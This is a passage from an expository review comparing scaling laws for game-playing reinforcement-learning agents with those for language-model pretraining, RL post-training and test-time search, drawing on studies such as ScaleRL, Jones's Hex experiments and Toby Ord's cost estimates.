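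The exponent for model size also affects how much compute training takes. If the brain anchor calls for a model a thousand times larger than any in the experiments, training it takes a million times as much compute with an exponent of 0.5, but only about 9,000 times as much with Dota 2's 0.76.

Hilton and colleagues' digit experiment supports Cotra's proportional rule only for long horizons. For short ones, most of the data needed is a fixed amount, so a longer horizon adds little to the total. Hilton and colleagues say it is unclear whether any realistic task has a horizon long enough for the rule to hold.

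Progress in language models has since made the long-horizon versions of the forecast less plausible. The models now complete programming tasks that take skilled people hours, but they learned much of what they need from pretraining, where the horizon is as short as possible. Developers did not have to multiply the whole training budget by the length of the tasks.

Horizon length may still matter. A job that takes a person five hours may have a short horizon for a model that can run a test and see the result within a minute. Human text also contains the lessons of long projects, so a model can learn from feedback that people waited years to get. And developers train language models with reinforcement learning after pretraining, when delayed rewards may still require more compute.

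Hilton and colleagues crudely estimated that their Dota agents, which were trained from scratch, would need 100 to 1,000 times as much experience as a person to reach the same skill level, even with a network of unlimited size. They expected pretraining to reduce this factor.

### Why power laws appear in both fields

One explanation of the shared form starts with Zipf's law. Under this law, a word's frequency is roughly proportional to 1 divided by its rank, so the tenth most common word appears about a tenth as often as the most common one. In 2023 Eric Michaud and colleagues suggested that the skills needed to predict text follow a similar law, with frequency proportional to 1 / rank^α, and that a network learns the most frequent skills first.

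If each skill takes up the same number of parameters, a network ten times larger knows ten times as many skills. Its avoidable loss comes from the skills it has not learned, and is proportional to how often the text calls for them. When α is greater than 1, adding up those frequencies gives

avoidable loss ∝ 1 / N^(α − 1)

where N is the number of parameters. If α is 1.5, for example, a network ten times larger has 32% of the avoidable loss. To match Kaplan's exponent of 0.076, α would have to be 1.076, close to the value for words. The corrected version of Hoffmann's law, which allows for the randomness of text, has an exponent of 0.348 and would need an α of about 1.35.

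Neumann and Gros tested the theory on AlphaZero, using board positions as stand-ins for skills. The frequencies of positions in Connect Four and Pentago followed a power law in rank, with exponents between about 0.8 and 1.0. This pattern comes mostly from the rules of the games. Suppose every turn offers seven moves and the players choose at random. Every game contains the starting position, a seventh of games contain any particular position after one move, and a forty-ninth contain any particular position after two. Each turn has seven times as many possible positions as the one before, and each position is a seventh as common, so frequency falls roughly as 1 / rank. Random play in the real games gave similar power laws.

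The agents also did best on the most frequent positions, as the theory predicts. Neumann and Gros compared the networks' evaluations of Connect Four positions with those of a perfect solver and found that the errors tended to be larger for rarer positions. This is surprising because the common positions come early in the game and are the hardest to solve by search, while the solver needed far less time for the rare ones.

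Neumann and Gros also tested the effect of making the agents' moves less random. As randomness fell, both the exponent for position frequencies and the exponent relating strength to network size changed. They argue that the first change caused the second, because the agents chose moves equally well throughout that range. But the two exponents did not follow the straight-line relation that the theory predicts for language. At the lowest levels of randomness, agents also repeated the same games so often that a few popular lines of play supplied most of the positions.

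A more basic difficulty is that the formula requires α to be greater than 1, and the measured values for board positions were 1 or less, so positions can't be the separate skills in the theory. A real skill, such as blocking a line of three, would apply to many positions, and nobody knows how to list such skills or count how often each is needed. Also, the theory explains loss, while the laws for board games describe playing strength. Neumann and Gros say that no full model yet connects the two.

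Power laws can also appear when nothing in the data follows one. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* trained transformers to predict the next point in random walks on a network of about 8,000 points. The links were placed at random, so most points had a similar number of them and no point was much more common than the rest. The loss still fell as a power law in both model size and data, and power laws fitted the results much better than exponential curves did.

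Predicting a random walk amounts to learning a table of probabilities, which helps explain the scaling law. Simply counting what follows each point would give an error that shrinks in inverse proportion to the amount of data. The experiment shows that a scaling law does not require Zipf's law, but Zipf-like patterns may still affect the exponent. When the same researchers trained transformers on increasingly realistic text, from sequences in which each token depended only on the one before to ordinary web pages, the average exponent for model size fell from about 0.98 to about 0.5.

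For language there is now a more specific theory of how loss depends on data. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, start from how far back in a text a model can find useful information. The statistical link between two tokens weakens with the distance between them, as distance^(−β). Random error in measuring that link shrinks as 1 divided by the square root of the amount of data. A model can use the link only when it stands out from the error, so the usable distance grows as data^(1/(2β)). The uncertainty about the next token that more context could remove falls as distance^(−γ). Putting these together gives

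avoidable loss ∝ data^(−γ/(2β))

For example, if β were 1, a hundred times as much text would let the model look ten times further back. Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ as 0.325 in a collection of simple stories and 0.265 in Wikipedia articles. They used γ and β to predict the exponent for each collection, without fitting anything to the scaling results, and the predictions agreed well with models they trained from scratch. The theory applies only when data are the limiting factor.

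This mechanism has no obvious counterpart in Connect Four, where a player needs to know only the current position, not the moves that led to it. The laws for language and board games may well have the same form but different causes. Many processes produce power laws, so finding one in both fields is weak evidence that the systems learn in the same way.

### What happens when the data change during training

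The strongest reason to expect the laws to differ is that a game agent's data change as it improves. The correct evaluation of a situation the agent has already seen can change too. In Craftax, where agents replaced one skill with another, the smaller network did better than the larger one only for a while.

There is a larger failure in two board games, Oware and checkers, where very large networks play worse than smaller ones. Neumann and Gros first saw this in Oware and blamed the way their program described the board. After finding the same problem in checkers, they now suggest that the rules of the two games are the cause.

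In both games, players remove pieces until one side has very few or none left. Many matches therefore end in the same few positions, which are as common as some opening positions. In Connect Four and Pentago, players fill the board instead, and there are far too many possible endings for any one to be common.

Neumann and Gros found that larger Oware networks evaluated late positions better and early positions worse. The largest network learned the early positions at first, then lost much of that knowledge as training continued. The loss mattered more than the gain because search can handle endings without much help from the network, while openings need accurate evaluation.

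They suggest that the cause is how stable the correct answers are. Near the end of a game, the result is almost settled, so the network is trained on the same answer throughout. The value of an opening depends on how well both players will play afterwards, which changes as the agent improves. A large network has room to learn many endings, and it may retain those while forgetting openings. In Michaud's theory, by contrast, a larger network learns rarer skills without forgetting the common ones.

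The explanation is still tentative, because the effect of the endings was harder to detect in checkers and removing all late positions from the Oware training data did not solve the problem.

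## Do language models trained by reinforcement learning improve as game agents did?

Since 2024, developers have trained language models with large amounts of reinforcement learning after pretraining. Game agents also learn by reinforcement learning, so the scaling laws for this stage are easier to compare with those for games than the pretraining laws are. The comparison is still imperfect, because language models start with what they learned in pretraining and practise on a fixed set of problems instead of against an opponent.

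### How a language model learns from checked answers

Khatri and colleagues used a typical procedure. The model wrote 16 separate attempts at a mathematics problem, each with up to about 12,000 tokens of reasoning followed by a solution. A program compared the final answer with the correct one or, for programming problems, ran the code on tests. A correct attempt earned a reward of 1 and an incorrect one −1.

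The training algorithm compares each attempt with the others at the same problem. If 4 of the 16 are correct, the average reward is −0.5, so the correct attempts are 1.5 above the average and the incorrect ones 0.5 below it. The algorithm then makes the tokens in correct attempts more likely and those in incorrect attempts less likely, in proportion to these differences. The best-known version of this method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), is a variant of PPO, the algorithm used to train OpenAI Five.

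As in self-play, most of the hardware produces data. Khatri and colleagues typically used 64 of their 80 GPUs to generate attempts and 16 to update the model. But the model can learn less from an attempt than AlphaZero can from a game. AlphaZero's tree search gives the network a better move to imitate at every position, while the language model's training signal is only whether the whole attempt succeeded, so the decisive step gets the same credit as the filler around it.

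### Training without an opponent

An agent in self-play keeps winning about half its games as it improves, because its opponent improves too. A mathematics problem stays equally hard, so an improving model can get all 16 attempts at it right. Each attempt then scores the same as the average, and the model learns nothing from them. The same happens when all 16 are wrong. The result of an attempt carries the most information, one bit on average, when the model succeeds half the time. This falls to 0.47 bits at a success rate of 90% and 0.08 bits at 99%.

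A fixed set of problems therefore becomes less useful for training as the model improves. Khatri and colleagues had about 53,000 mathematics problems, so longer training repeated them. They permanently dropped each problem once the model solved it at least 90% of the time, which raised the pass rate the model could eventually reach. Developers have to find or write harder problems, whereas self-play supplies stronger opponents automatically.

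Game agents and language models also start reinforcement learning from different points. AlphaZero began with random play and could still learn from it, because in a game like Go one of two random players has to win. A language model with random parameters would write gibberish and practically never solve a problem. Pretraining makes the first successes possible, and it usually takes far more compute than the training that follows. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a 2025 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, used 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of its pretraining compute. A scaling law that counts only reinforcement learning leaves out most of the compute used to train such a model.

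### An S-shaped law for the pass rate

The formula that Khatri and colleagues fitted is

pass rate = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

where C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, in GPU-hours. R_0 is the pass rate at the start and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. They measured the pass rate on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training.

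The whole study took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, including one run of 100,000 GPU-hours on a model with 8 billion parameters. For that run, the fitted ceiling was 64.5%, the midpoint was 10,909 GPU-hours and B was 1.70. The formula describes one model as its training continues, with the problems held fixed, so it is closer to OpenAI Five's learning curve than to Kaplan's laws.

Khatri and colleagues tested their S-shaped curve by fitting it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and extending it to 100,000. The pass rate followed the forecast closely. A power law fitted to the same data predicted a ceiling of 100%, although the pass rate was levelling off near 65%. When they left the first 5,000 hours out of the fit, the power law's ceiling fell to 74%, while the S-shaped curve still gave 64.5%.

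The forecast was easier than the doubling of compute suggests. According to the fitted constants, the model had made 93% of its possible gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% by the end of the run. Even if it had started with a pass rate of zero, the second half of the run would have added only about three percentage points, and the uncertainty in the ceiling, estimated from repeated runs, was about two points. The shorter forecasts, from 8,000 to 16,000 GPU-hours, also began after the model had made about 90% of the gain. Zheng and colleagues' forecasts for StarPilot and Craftax were a harder test, because those agents were still improving.

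Forecasting from earlier in training is difficult because the data don't yet show where the curve will flatten. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that only runs long enough to reach this ceiling can identify it reliably. The paper instead fits a straight line against the logarithm of compute, which approximates the S-shaped curve before it flattens.

### What moved the ceiling and what only changed the speed

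Some changes to the training raised the ceiling at the price of slower progress early on:

| Run | Ceiling | Midpoint (GPU-hours) | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe, 8 billion parameters | 61.0% | 2,542 | 1.92 |
| Longer attempts, up to about 32,000 tokens | 64.5% | 11,272 | 1.89 |
| Larger batches, 2,048 attempts instead of 768 | 64.5% | 10,909 | 1.70 |
| Larger model, Llama 4 Scout | 71.0% | 4,242 | 1.65 |

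These constants imply that the standard run had made half of its possible gain after 2,542 GPU-hours, when the run with larger batches had made about 8%. A developer comparing the two then would have chosen the standard recipe, which has the lower ceiling. Small Craftax runs could similarly mislead a developer about model size. Scout, which uses about 17 billion of its parameters for each token, passed the smaller model's final performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

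Numerical precision had a surprisingly large effect on the ceiling. The software that generates the attempts and the software that updates the model calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, which distorts the updates. Computing the final layer in 32-bit precision reduced this mismatch and raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Changing the rule that limits how far each update can move the model also raised the ceiling. Changing how rewards are scaled and averaged over tokens mostly affected how fast the model improved.

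Khatri and colleagues then combined their best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and undid them one at a time. Every version reached nearly the same ceiling, including the one without the more precise arithmetic, so a choice that sets the ceiling in one recipe may make little difference in another. But the extra precision still helped on Scout.

### A pass rate as a win rate

The S-shaped formula looks unlike the laws for board games. But if the pass rate starts at 0 and its ceiling is 100%, the formula is the same as the one for a game agent's chance of beating a fixed opponent. Suppose that the agent's playing strength follows a power law:

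strength of agent = k × C^b

Let C_mid be the compute at which the agent is exactly as strong as its opponent. The opponent's strength is then k × C_mid^b, and the win-rate formula behind Elo gives

win rate = k × C^b / (k × C^b + k × C_mid^b) = 1 / (1 + (C_mid / C)^b).

This is Khatri's formula with R_0 = 0, A = 1 and B = b. With these values, the odds of success (successes divided by failures) grow as a power of compute, as a game agent's odds of winning do. The comparison treats the problem set as an opponent that never improves. It is inferred from the two formulas, and Khatri and colleagues do not report it.

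The exponents still can't be compared directly. With Connect Four's exponent of 0.55, an agent needs about 3,000 times as much compute to go from winning 10% of its games to winning 90%. With the exponent of 1.70 from the longest ScaleRL run, the language model needs only 13 times as much to go from 10% to 90% of its possible gain. This doesn't mean the language model learns faster, because its curve covers only the distance between its level after pretraining and the ceiling of one recipe, while the Connect Four agents started from random play.

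A pass rate also averages over problems of different difficulty, so it resembles a win rate against both weak and strong opponents. Such an average rises more gradually than the win rate against any single opponent. Changing the mix of problems could therefore change B even if the model learned in the same way.

### What a ceiling below 100% means

In Hex, the ceiling is perfect play, which depends only on the game. The 64.5% ceiling on the mathematics problems also depends on the model, the recipe and the limit on the length of the model's reasoning. Scout's ceiling on the same problems was higher, so the problems alone don't set the limit. OpenAI Five similarly got stuck below the level that Rerun later reached.

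The ceiling may also depend on what the model could already do. Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model tries, so it may mostly teach the model to choose its better approaches more often. One way to test this is to give the model many attempts at each problem and count it as solved if any succeeds. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two language models on mathematics problems and compared them with the originals using up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The most common result, especially in mathematics, was that the trained model solved more problems than the original with one attempt but fewer with 1,024.

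Some tasks on which the original model rarely succeeded were exceptions. On BoxNet, a puzzle task, training raised one of the models' success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt, and from 34% to 51% with 1,024 attempts. So reinforcement learning can also let a model solve problems that the original would have missed even with a thousand tries.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues also sorted the solutions to 240 questions by strategy. The average number of different strategies per question, in up to 16 attempts, fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that had not appeared in any of the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. Some of those strategies may have been rare in the original model rather than new, and 16 attempts are too few to tell. AlphaZero had no existing strategies to draw on when it started training.

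*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* found that a model's pretraining loss predicted its performance after extensive reinforcement learning more accurately than its performance before any. Only the models with 20 million parameters had enough data to estimate a performance ceiling, and pretraining loss predicted that ceiling too. If this holds for large models, the scaling laws for pretraining partly determine the best performance that reinforcement learning can reach.

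### Model size and repeated problems

Khatri's formula holds the model's size fixed. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, varied it by training models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on about 50,000 mathematics problems. On 500 problems kept out of training, the share that each model got wrong followed

failure rate = constant × compute^(−k), with k = k_max / (1 + N_0 / N)

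where N is the number of parameters and the constant also depends on N. A model with N_0 parameters improves with half the maximum exponent, and a model three times larger with three-quarters of it. Larger models therefore learn more efficiently, but each increase in size helps less, and the benefit was already shrinking beyond 32 billion parameters. Constants fitted to the models up to that size predicted the exponent for the 72-billion-parameter model well. The same formula also fitted models from the Llama 3 family.

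This power law has no ceiling, so it implies that enough compute would eliminate failures. The conflict with ScaleRL is less serious than it looks, because even the largest Qwen model failed about 41% of the test problems, and an S-shaped curve can look like a power law over such a limited range of failure rates. The experiments also could not have revealed a ceiling much above the 59% of problems that the model solved.

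Larger models usually did better for the same reinforcement learning compute, although the 32-billion-parameter model led the 72-billion one at first because it could make more updates. These results don't give a compute-optimal model size like Chinchilla's or those for Connect Four, because they leave out the compute used for pretraining, which is greater for larger models.

Tan and colleagues also trained models on smaller sets of problems, repeating each set more often to keep the total amount of training the same. Up to 25 repetitions did no significant harm, but 100 led to overfitting. Repetition did less harm here than it did to OpenAI Five because language models write new attempts each time a problem repeats, which gives them new experience to train on.

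### Dividing a budget between problems and attempts

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, studied how to spend a given number of attempts. The total is

attempts = problems per update × attempts per problem × number of updates

so a developer who wants more attempts at each problem has to accept fewer problems per update or fewer updates. They spent about 120,000 GPU-hours testing combinations on three language models.

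The best number of attempts per problem grew with the compute budget and then levelled off. On problems that the original model solved 30% to 60% of the time, it levelled off at 512, and 2,048 attempts gave no further improvement. On problems that the model solved at most once in 16 attempts, the best number levelled off lower. More attempts would have used compute on problems that the model still couldn't solve, and that compute was better used for more frequent updates from problems it sometimes solved.

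On the easier set, the extra attempts mainly made the model more reliable, so that it got a problem right four times out of four, while on the harder set they mainly helped it find its first correct solutions. Varying the number of problems per update changed the pass rate on the easier set by about 2%, compared with 9% for the number of attempts.

The best batch size for Zheng and colleagues' game agents also grew with compute, as its 0.39 power in StarPilot and its 0.26 power in Craftax, and they fitted no upper limit. Their games generate new levels, while a language model trains repeatedly on the same problems. When Cheng, Xie and colleagues trained on 500 problems instead of 6,000, the best number of attempts levelled off at 256, and 512 led to overfitting.

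They also found that, even on the easier set, the model ended training with a pass rate near zero on some problems it had originally solved at least 30% of the time. Updates that helped with one problem had made others worse. Using more attempts per problem spread the improvement more evenly. Zheng and colleagues had suspected similar interference in the game Craftax.

### Does reinforcement learning scale as well as pretraining?

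In February 2026 Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that Anthropic was seeing "the same scaling in RL that we saw for pre-training." He described performance as log-linear in the amount of training, so each tenfold increase in training adds roughly the same number of percentage points. He said this held for a wide variety of tasks, not only mathematics contests, and that it fitted his 2017 memo on compute, which he wrote with AlphaGo, Dota and language models in mind.

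Amodei gave no figures, and he runs a company that depends on investors' willingness to pay for compute. Patel had objected that there was no publicly known scaling law for reinforcement learning comparable to those for pretraining. Even if Amodei is right about the straight lines, they don't show that reinforcement learning is as efficient as pretraining, because a straight line can rise slowly.

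The philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), accepted the straight lines and measured their slopes. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, it published two graphs of accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition. One showed the effect of more reinforcement learning, and the other the effect of more test-time compute. OpenAI left the amounts of compute off the axes, but a later version gave relative values. Ord also used a graph that OpenAI showed when it launched o1's successor, o3. His readings are in the first three columns:

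| What increased | Increase in compute | Accuracy | Exponent of the odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-time compute, o1 | 100 times | 20% to 80% | 0.60 |
| Reinforcement learning, o1 | 100 times | 33% to 66% | 0.30 |
| Reinforcement learning, o1 and o3 | 10,000 times | 26% to 88% | 0.33 |

The last column converts the accuracies into odds, as in the win-rate formula. Going from 20% to 80% accuracy multiplies the odds by 16, from 1:4 to 4:1. This takes 100 times the compute with an exponent of 0.60, and about 10,000 times with an exponent of 0.30. Ord reached the same figures from the slopes of the lines.

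The odds also allow a fairer comparison with games than the ScaleRL exponent does. In CoinRun, an agent's odds of reaching the coin grew as compute to the power of 0.40 or 0.48, depending on the difficulty. OpenAI's models therefore improved only somewhat more slowly with reinforcement learning than the CoinRun agents did. The comparison is rough because Ord read the values off graphs and the compute figures for the language models exclude pretraining.

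### Why Ord expects the costs to become prohibitive

Scaling up reinforcement learning has added little to total training compute because developers began with so little of it. If it uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises the total from 1.01 to 1.10 times the pretraining compute, or by about 9%. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. In July 2025, xAI, Musk's AI company, showed a chart suggesting that its Grok 4 model had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

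Ord then estimated what it would take to match one step between GPT generations, each of which had used about 100 times the pretraining compute of the last. He relied on an earlier estimate that 100 times the training compute is worth about 1,000 times the test-time compute. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases as test-time compute for the same gain, so it would have to grow a millionfold. He calculated that scaling it up that much from Grok 4's level would take five years of the world's electricity production. He expected one or two more jumps from increasing reinforcement learning 10 or 100 times, after which further gains would be expensive.

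The slope of o1's line is the best-supported part of this argument, since the o3 graph is consistent with it. The millionfold figure has much weaker support. One of the two estimates behind it is the exchange rate that Jones measured in Hex, so the predicted compute for training language models depends partly on a measurement from a board game. Ord calls the result an educated guess.

In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Ord had proposed a reason for the poor scaling. Late in pretraining, each token offers a model about three bits of new information. An attempt at a hard problem may take more than 10,000 tokens and reveal only whether it succeeded, which is at most one bit. Such an attempt offers at least 30,000 times less information per token than pretraining. Ord cautioned that these figures are upper limits on what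 a model could learn, not measurements of what it does learn, and that some bits are more useful than others.

### Replies to the cost argument

A constant disadvantage, even a factor of 30,000, would shift the line for reinforcement learning without changing its slope. The line would flatten only if the disadvantage grew during training.

This can happen when attempts get longer, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers steadily did during training. If the length of an attempt grows in proportion to the number of updates, total compute grows as the square of that number. A hundred times the compute then allows only ten times as many updates, which halves the slope. If o1's attempts grew in this way, its exponent per update would have been about 0.60 instead of 0.30. Limiting the length would save compute, but Khatri and colleagues found that longer attempts raised the ceiling on performance, so the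 loss in performance might outweigh the savings.

A shortage of good problems would also flatten the line. The IsoCompute experiments support this explanation, since a larger problem set let the model benefit from more attempts before it overfitted. Developers can ease such a shortage by finding more problems. Adding compute was easier while reinforcement learning was a small expense, but as the compute bill grows, problems become comparatively cheap.

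Developers can also combine the two kinds of training. Scout matched the smaller model with only a sixth of the reinforcement learning, and a lower pretraining loss predicted better results after reinforcement learning. Ord's estimate of a millionfold increase assumes that reinforcement learning produces the whole improvement. Combining it with better pretraining could take far less compute, although pretraining also has diminishing returns.

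Better training methods can improve results without more compute, as the change in numerical precision did for ScaleRL. This doesn't clearly weaken Ord's case, because OpenAI probably improved its methods between o1 and o3, so the extra compute may account for less of the rise from 26% to 88% than the graph suggests.

A single slope may not describe all tasks. Cheng, Huang and colleagues fitted both the S-shaped curve and the straight line to early training and checked them against later results. The forecasts' accuracy varied with the mixture of training problems and the subject of the test. AIME is a single mathematics competition, and Ord knew of no comparable training curves from OpenAI for any other benchmark.

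## Did the trade between training and thinking time carry over?

Most of the scaling laws so far hold test-time compute fixed, but a trained system can also improve by using more compute for each move or answer. Game researchers measured this effect first, and language model developers began to rely on it in 2024 with reasoning models such as o1.

### Why search makes a player stronger

A trained network evaluates a position in one pass, and some of its evaluations are wrong. Search tries possible moves in a copy of the game and evaluates the resulting positions, which are often easier to assess. For example, a network may fail to detect that giving up a queen wins the game, but search can reach the checkmate by playing a few moves ahead. It then uses that result to re-evaluate the current position, assuming both players choose their best moves.

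Chess programs depended on search long before they used neural networks. In 1982 Ken Thompson, co-designer of the chess machine Belle, reported matches between versions of a chess program that looked different numbers of plies ahead (a ply is one player's move). Each extra ply added roughly 200 rating points, though the gains shrank at greater depths. An extra ply took perhaps five or six times as much computation, so doubling the speed was worth about 80 points.

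AlphaGo Zero reached a Go rating of 5,185, more than 1,500 points above the best human players, according to the blog post *Truth from Zero* (2017). Without search during play, its rating fell to about 3,000. Noam Brown, who built poker programs and later worked on o1 at OpenAI, discussed this drop in the Stanford CS25 lecture *Strategic Games* and put the threshold for superhuman play at about 3,600. By that measure, the network alone was well below superhuman level, even though it had learned from search throughout its training.

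Brown's rule of thumb was that gaining 120 points requires doubling either the search or the model size and training. This is the two-to-one rule from Hex, since a player with a 120-point lead wins two-thirds of games. He rounded the gap to 2,000 points, or about 17 doublings, and concluded that the network would need about 100,000 times more scale to do without search. The unrounded gap gives about 300,000 times. Both figures come from extending the rule far beyond the scale of any Go network that anyone had trained.

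### The poker result

Brown had reached the same figure earlier in poker. Research teams entered programs in an annual competition. To make the game manageable, they sorted similar hands into groups and learned one strategy for each group. More groups allowed finer distinctions, much as more parameters do. Brown told the podcast No Priors that his team's program went from 5,000 groups to 30,000 and then 90,000, and that each version beat the last.

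In 2015 the program lost to four professionals over 80,000 hands. It had trained for about two months but acted almost instantly, while the professionals stopped to think about difficult decisions. Brown tested the effect of adding search by measuring how much each version would lose to an opponent that exploited all its weaknesses. Using a hundred times as many groups halved this loss. Search cut it to about a seventh. Extrapolating from the versions without search, he estimated that matching this would take about 100,000 times as many groups, while his team had managed a hundredfold increase in three years.

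The factor of 100,000 is again an extrapolation, and the experiment used a medium-sized version of poker, according to slides from Brown's lecture in *RL for LLMs* (Brown, 2026). Later matches support the direction of the result. In 2017 a new program with search beat four professionals by a large margin over 120,000 hands. In 2019 Pluribus, a program for six-player poker, beat professionals after training that cost less than $150. Brown called Pluribus an algorithmic improvement that would have been possible 20 years earlier.

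The search methods used in chess don't work directly in poker. A chess position has a definite value, but the value of a poker position depends on how the players would act with other hands they might hold. A large bet is worth more if the opponent has to suspect a bluff. Brown, Sandholm and Amos dealt with this in *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* by letting the opponent choose among several strategies at the point where the search stops. Search therefore helped in both kinds of game, but researchers had to invent a new method for poker.

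### What training buys in Hex

Brown compared programs with and without search. Jones measured the trade more finely on the 9×9 Hex board, in an experiment that Jared Kaplan had suggested. He took agents saved at different stages of training and tested each one with searches of 1 to 512 positions per move. An agent with ten times as much training compute needed only about one-fifteenth of the test-time compute to reach the same rating. This trade held down to a search of one position, the smallest possible.

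Suppose an agent's network takes 500,000 operations to judge a position, which is about what Jones needed for perfect play on this board. At his exchange rate, these agents would be equally strong:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Positions searched per move | Compute per move (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 450 | 225 million |
| 10^15 | 30 | 15 million |
| 10^16 | 2 | 1 million |

Moving from the first row to the second takes 9 × 10^14 FLOP of extra training and saves 210 million FLOP per move, so the savings equal the extra training after about 4.3 million moves. The next step takes ten times as much extra training and saves only 14 million FLOP per move, so breaking even takes about 640 million moves. The best division of compute between training and thinking time therefore depends on how many moves the agent will make.

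In Jones's main law, ten times as much training added about 510 rating points. By the exchange rate between training and search, 15 times as much search should add the same. That is about 130 points per doubling of search, close to Brown's 120 for Go.

Jones was surprised by how easily one kind of compute replaced the other, because choosing a move takes so much less compute than training. His explanation was that search has to find a good choice for only one position, while training has to improve the network across all the positions that might come up. In the first row of the table, the search for one move uses less than a four-hundred-thousandth of the training compute, but all of the search compute goes to the position on the board.

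### Longer reasoning and repeated attempts

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so the simplest way to use more computation on a question is to generate more tokens. In a long chain of reasoning, the model writes intermediate results that later steps can use, and it can try another approach if one fails. In repeated sampling, it answers the same question many times, and a rule determines the final answer.

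The rule for choosing among attempts matters a great deal. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. With enough attempts, a majority vote will almost always choose the wrong answer. If a program can identify the right answer, ten attempts will produce it 97% of the time. Voting raised the score of Google's Minerva model on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 33.6% to 50.3%, but Brown notes that the gains stopped before 100 attempts.

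Snell, Lee and colleagues made an early systematic study of the trade in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024). They used a version of Google's PaLM 2 on 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, sorted into five difficulty levels by how often the model solved them. A second network, the verifier, estimated how likely each step of a solution was to lead to a correct answer. They compared choosing the best of many complete solutions with two kinds of search that used the verifier to decide which partial solutions to continue. They also trained a model to revise its own answers.

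They then asked whether a small model with extra test-time compute could match a model about 14 times larger that answered once. A model M times larger costs M times as much to train and to run. For the same total, the small model can multiply its compute per question by

M + 3 × (M − 1) × (pretraining tokens / tokens generated in use).

With M = 14, the small model gets about 258 times as much compute per question if it generates 0.16 tokens in use for every pretraining token. If it generates 22, it gets only about 16 times as much, because most of the larger model's compute then goes to running it rather than training it.

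Extra test-time compute generally worked better on easy and medium questions or when the model would be used lightly, while a larger model generally worked better on hard questions or under heavy use. On the hardest questions, no form of search made much progress. Snell and colleagues concluded that training compute and test-time compute cannot be exchanged one for one. Their comparison somewhat favored test-time compute, because the larger model got no extra attempts and they did not count the compute used to estimate each question's difficulty.

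### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Later studies found larger effects. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a 1-billion-parameter model using search and a verifier outscored a 405-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, the same set of 500 problems. The best method depended on the model, the verifier and the difficulty of the problem, so the result is evidence of what careful tuning can do on one kind of task.

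The closest counterpart to Jones's measurement comes from MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*. A model needed 111,300 tokens to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. A model with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million, about 14 times as many. The resemblance to Jones's factor of 15 is partly accidental, because MIRI counted tokens and Jones counted operations. If both models were compute-optimal, the one with less training would have about a third of the parameters, so it would need only about 4.5 times as many operations.

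*Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) surveyed several techniques. According to MIRI's summary, it estimated that cutting training compute by a factor of 10 required 10 to 100 times as much test-time compute. Jones's rate is within that range, but the range is too wide to establish a shared constant.

Ord's forecast of a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning depends on the exact rate. He cited Jones and the research institute Epoch AI for his thousandfold figure, but Jones's rate gives 15 × 15, or 225, for a hundredfold increase in training. Using 225 would reduce the forecast to about 50,000-fold. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* questions the other half of the calculation, the slopes of OpenAI's graphs, because Ord read them from a few points on axes without numbers.

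How a model will be used can also change how developers should train it. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) combines Hoffmann's law with a formula for the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. When the compute for those attempts is included, the best choice is a much smaller model trained on far more text than Hoffmann's law recommends. Small networks had a similar advantage in board games, where they can search more positions in the same time.

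Repeated attempts can also be faster than longer reasoning, because separate attempts can run at once while a chain of reasoning has to be written in order. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, tested both on MATH-500 with a 32-billion-parameter model. Longer chains used fewer tokens, but parallel attempts could reach the same accuracy up to 1.6 times as fast.

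### How much of the gain comes from longer answers

Reinforcement learning makes a model better at reasoning and also makes it write more, and either can raise its score. In October 2025 Ord tried to separate the two effects by comparing Anthropic's reasoning model Claude Sonnet 3.7 with an earlier version of Sonnet, which he assumed 3.7 had been trained from.

He first drew the line relating the reasoning model's score to the length of its answers. He then read off the score it would get with answers as short as the earlier model's. Any improvement at that length he credited to training, and the rest to longer answers:

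| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Practice AIME problems | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The reasoning model's answers were up to 30 times as long, and a developer pays for that length every time someone uses the model. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had earlier attributed about half the gain to training and half to longer answers. They measured the effect of training alone by turning off the reasoning model's thinking, but its answers were still about twice as long as the earlier model's, so their estimate for training included some of the benefit of length.

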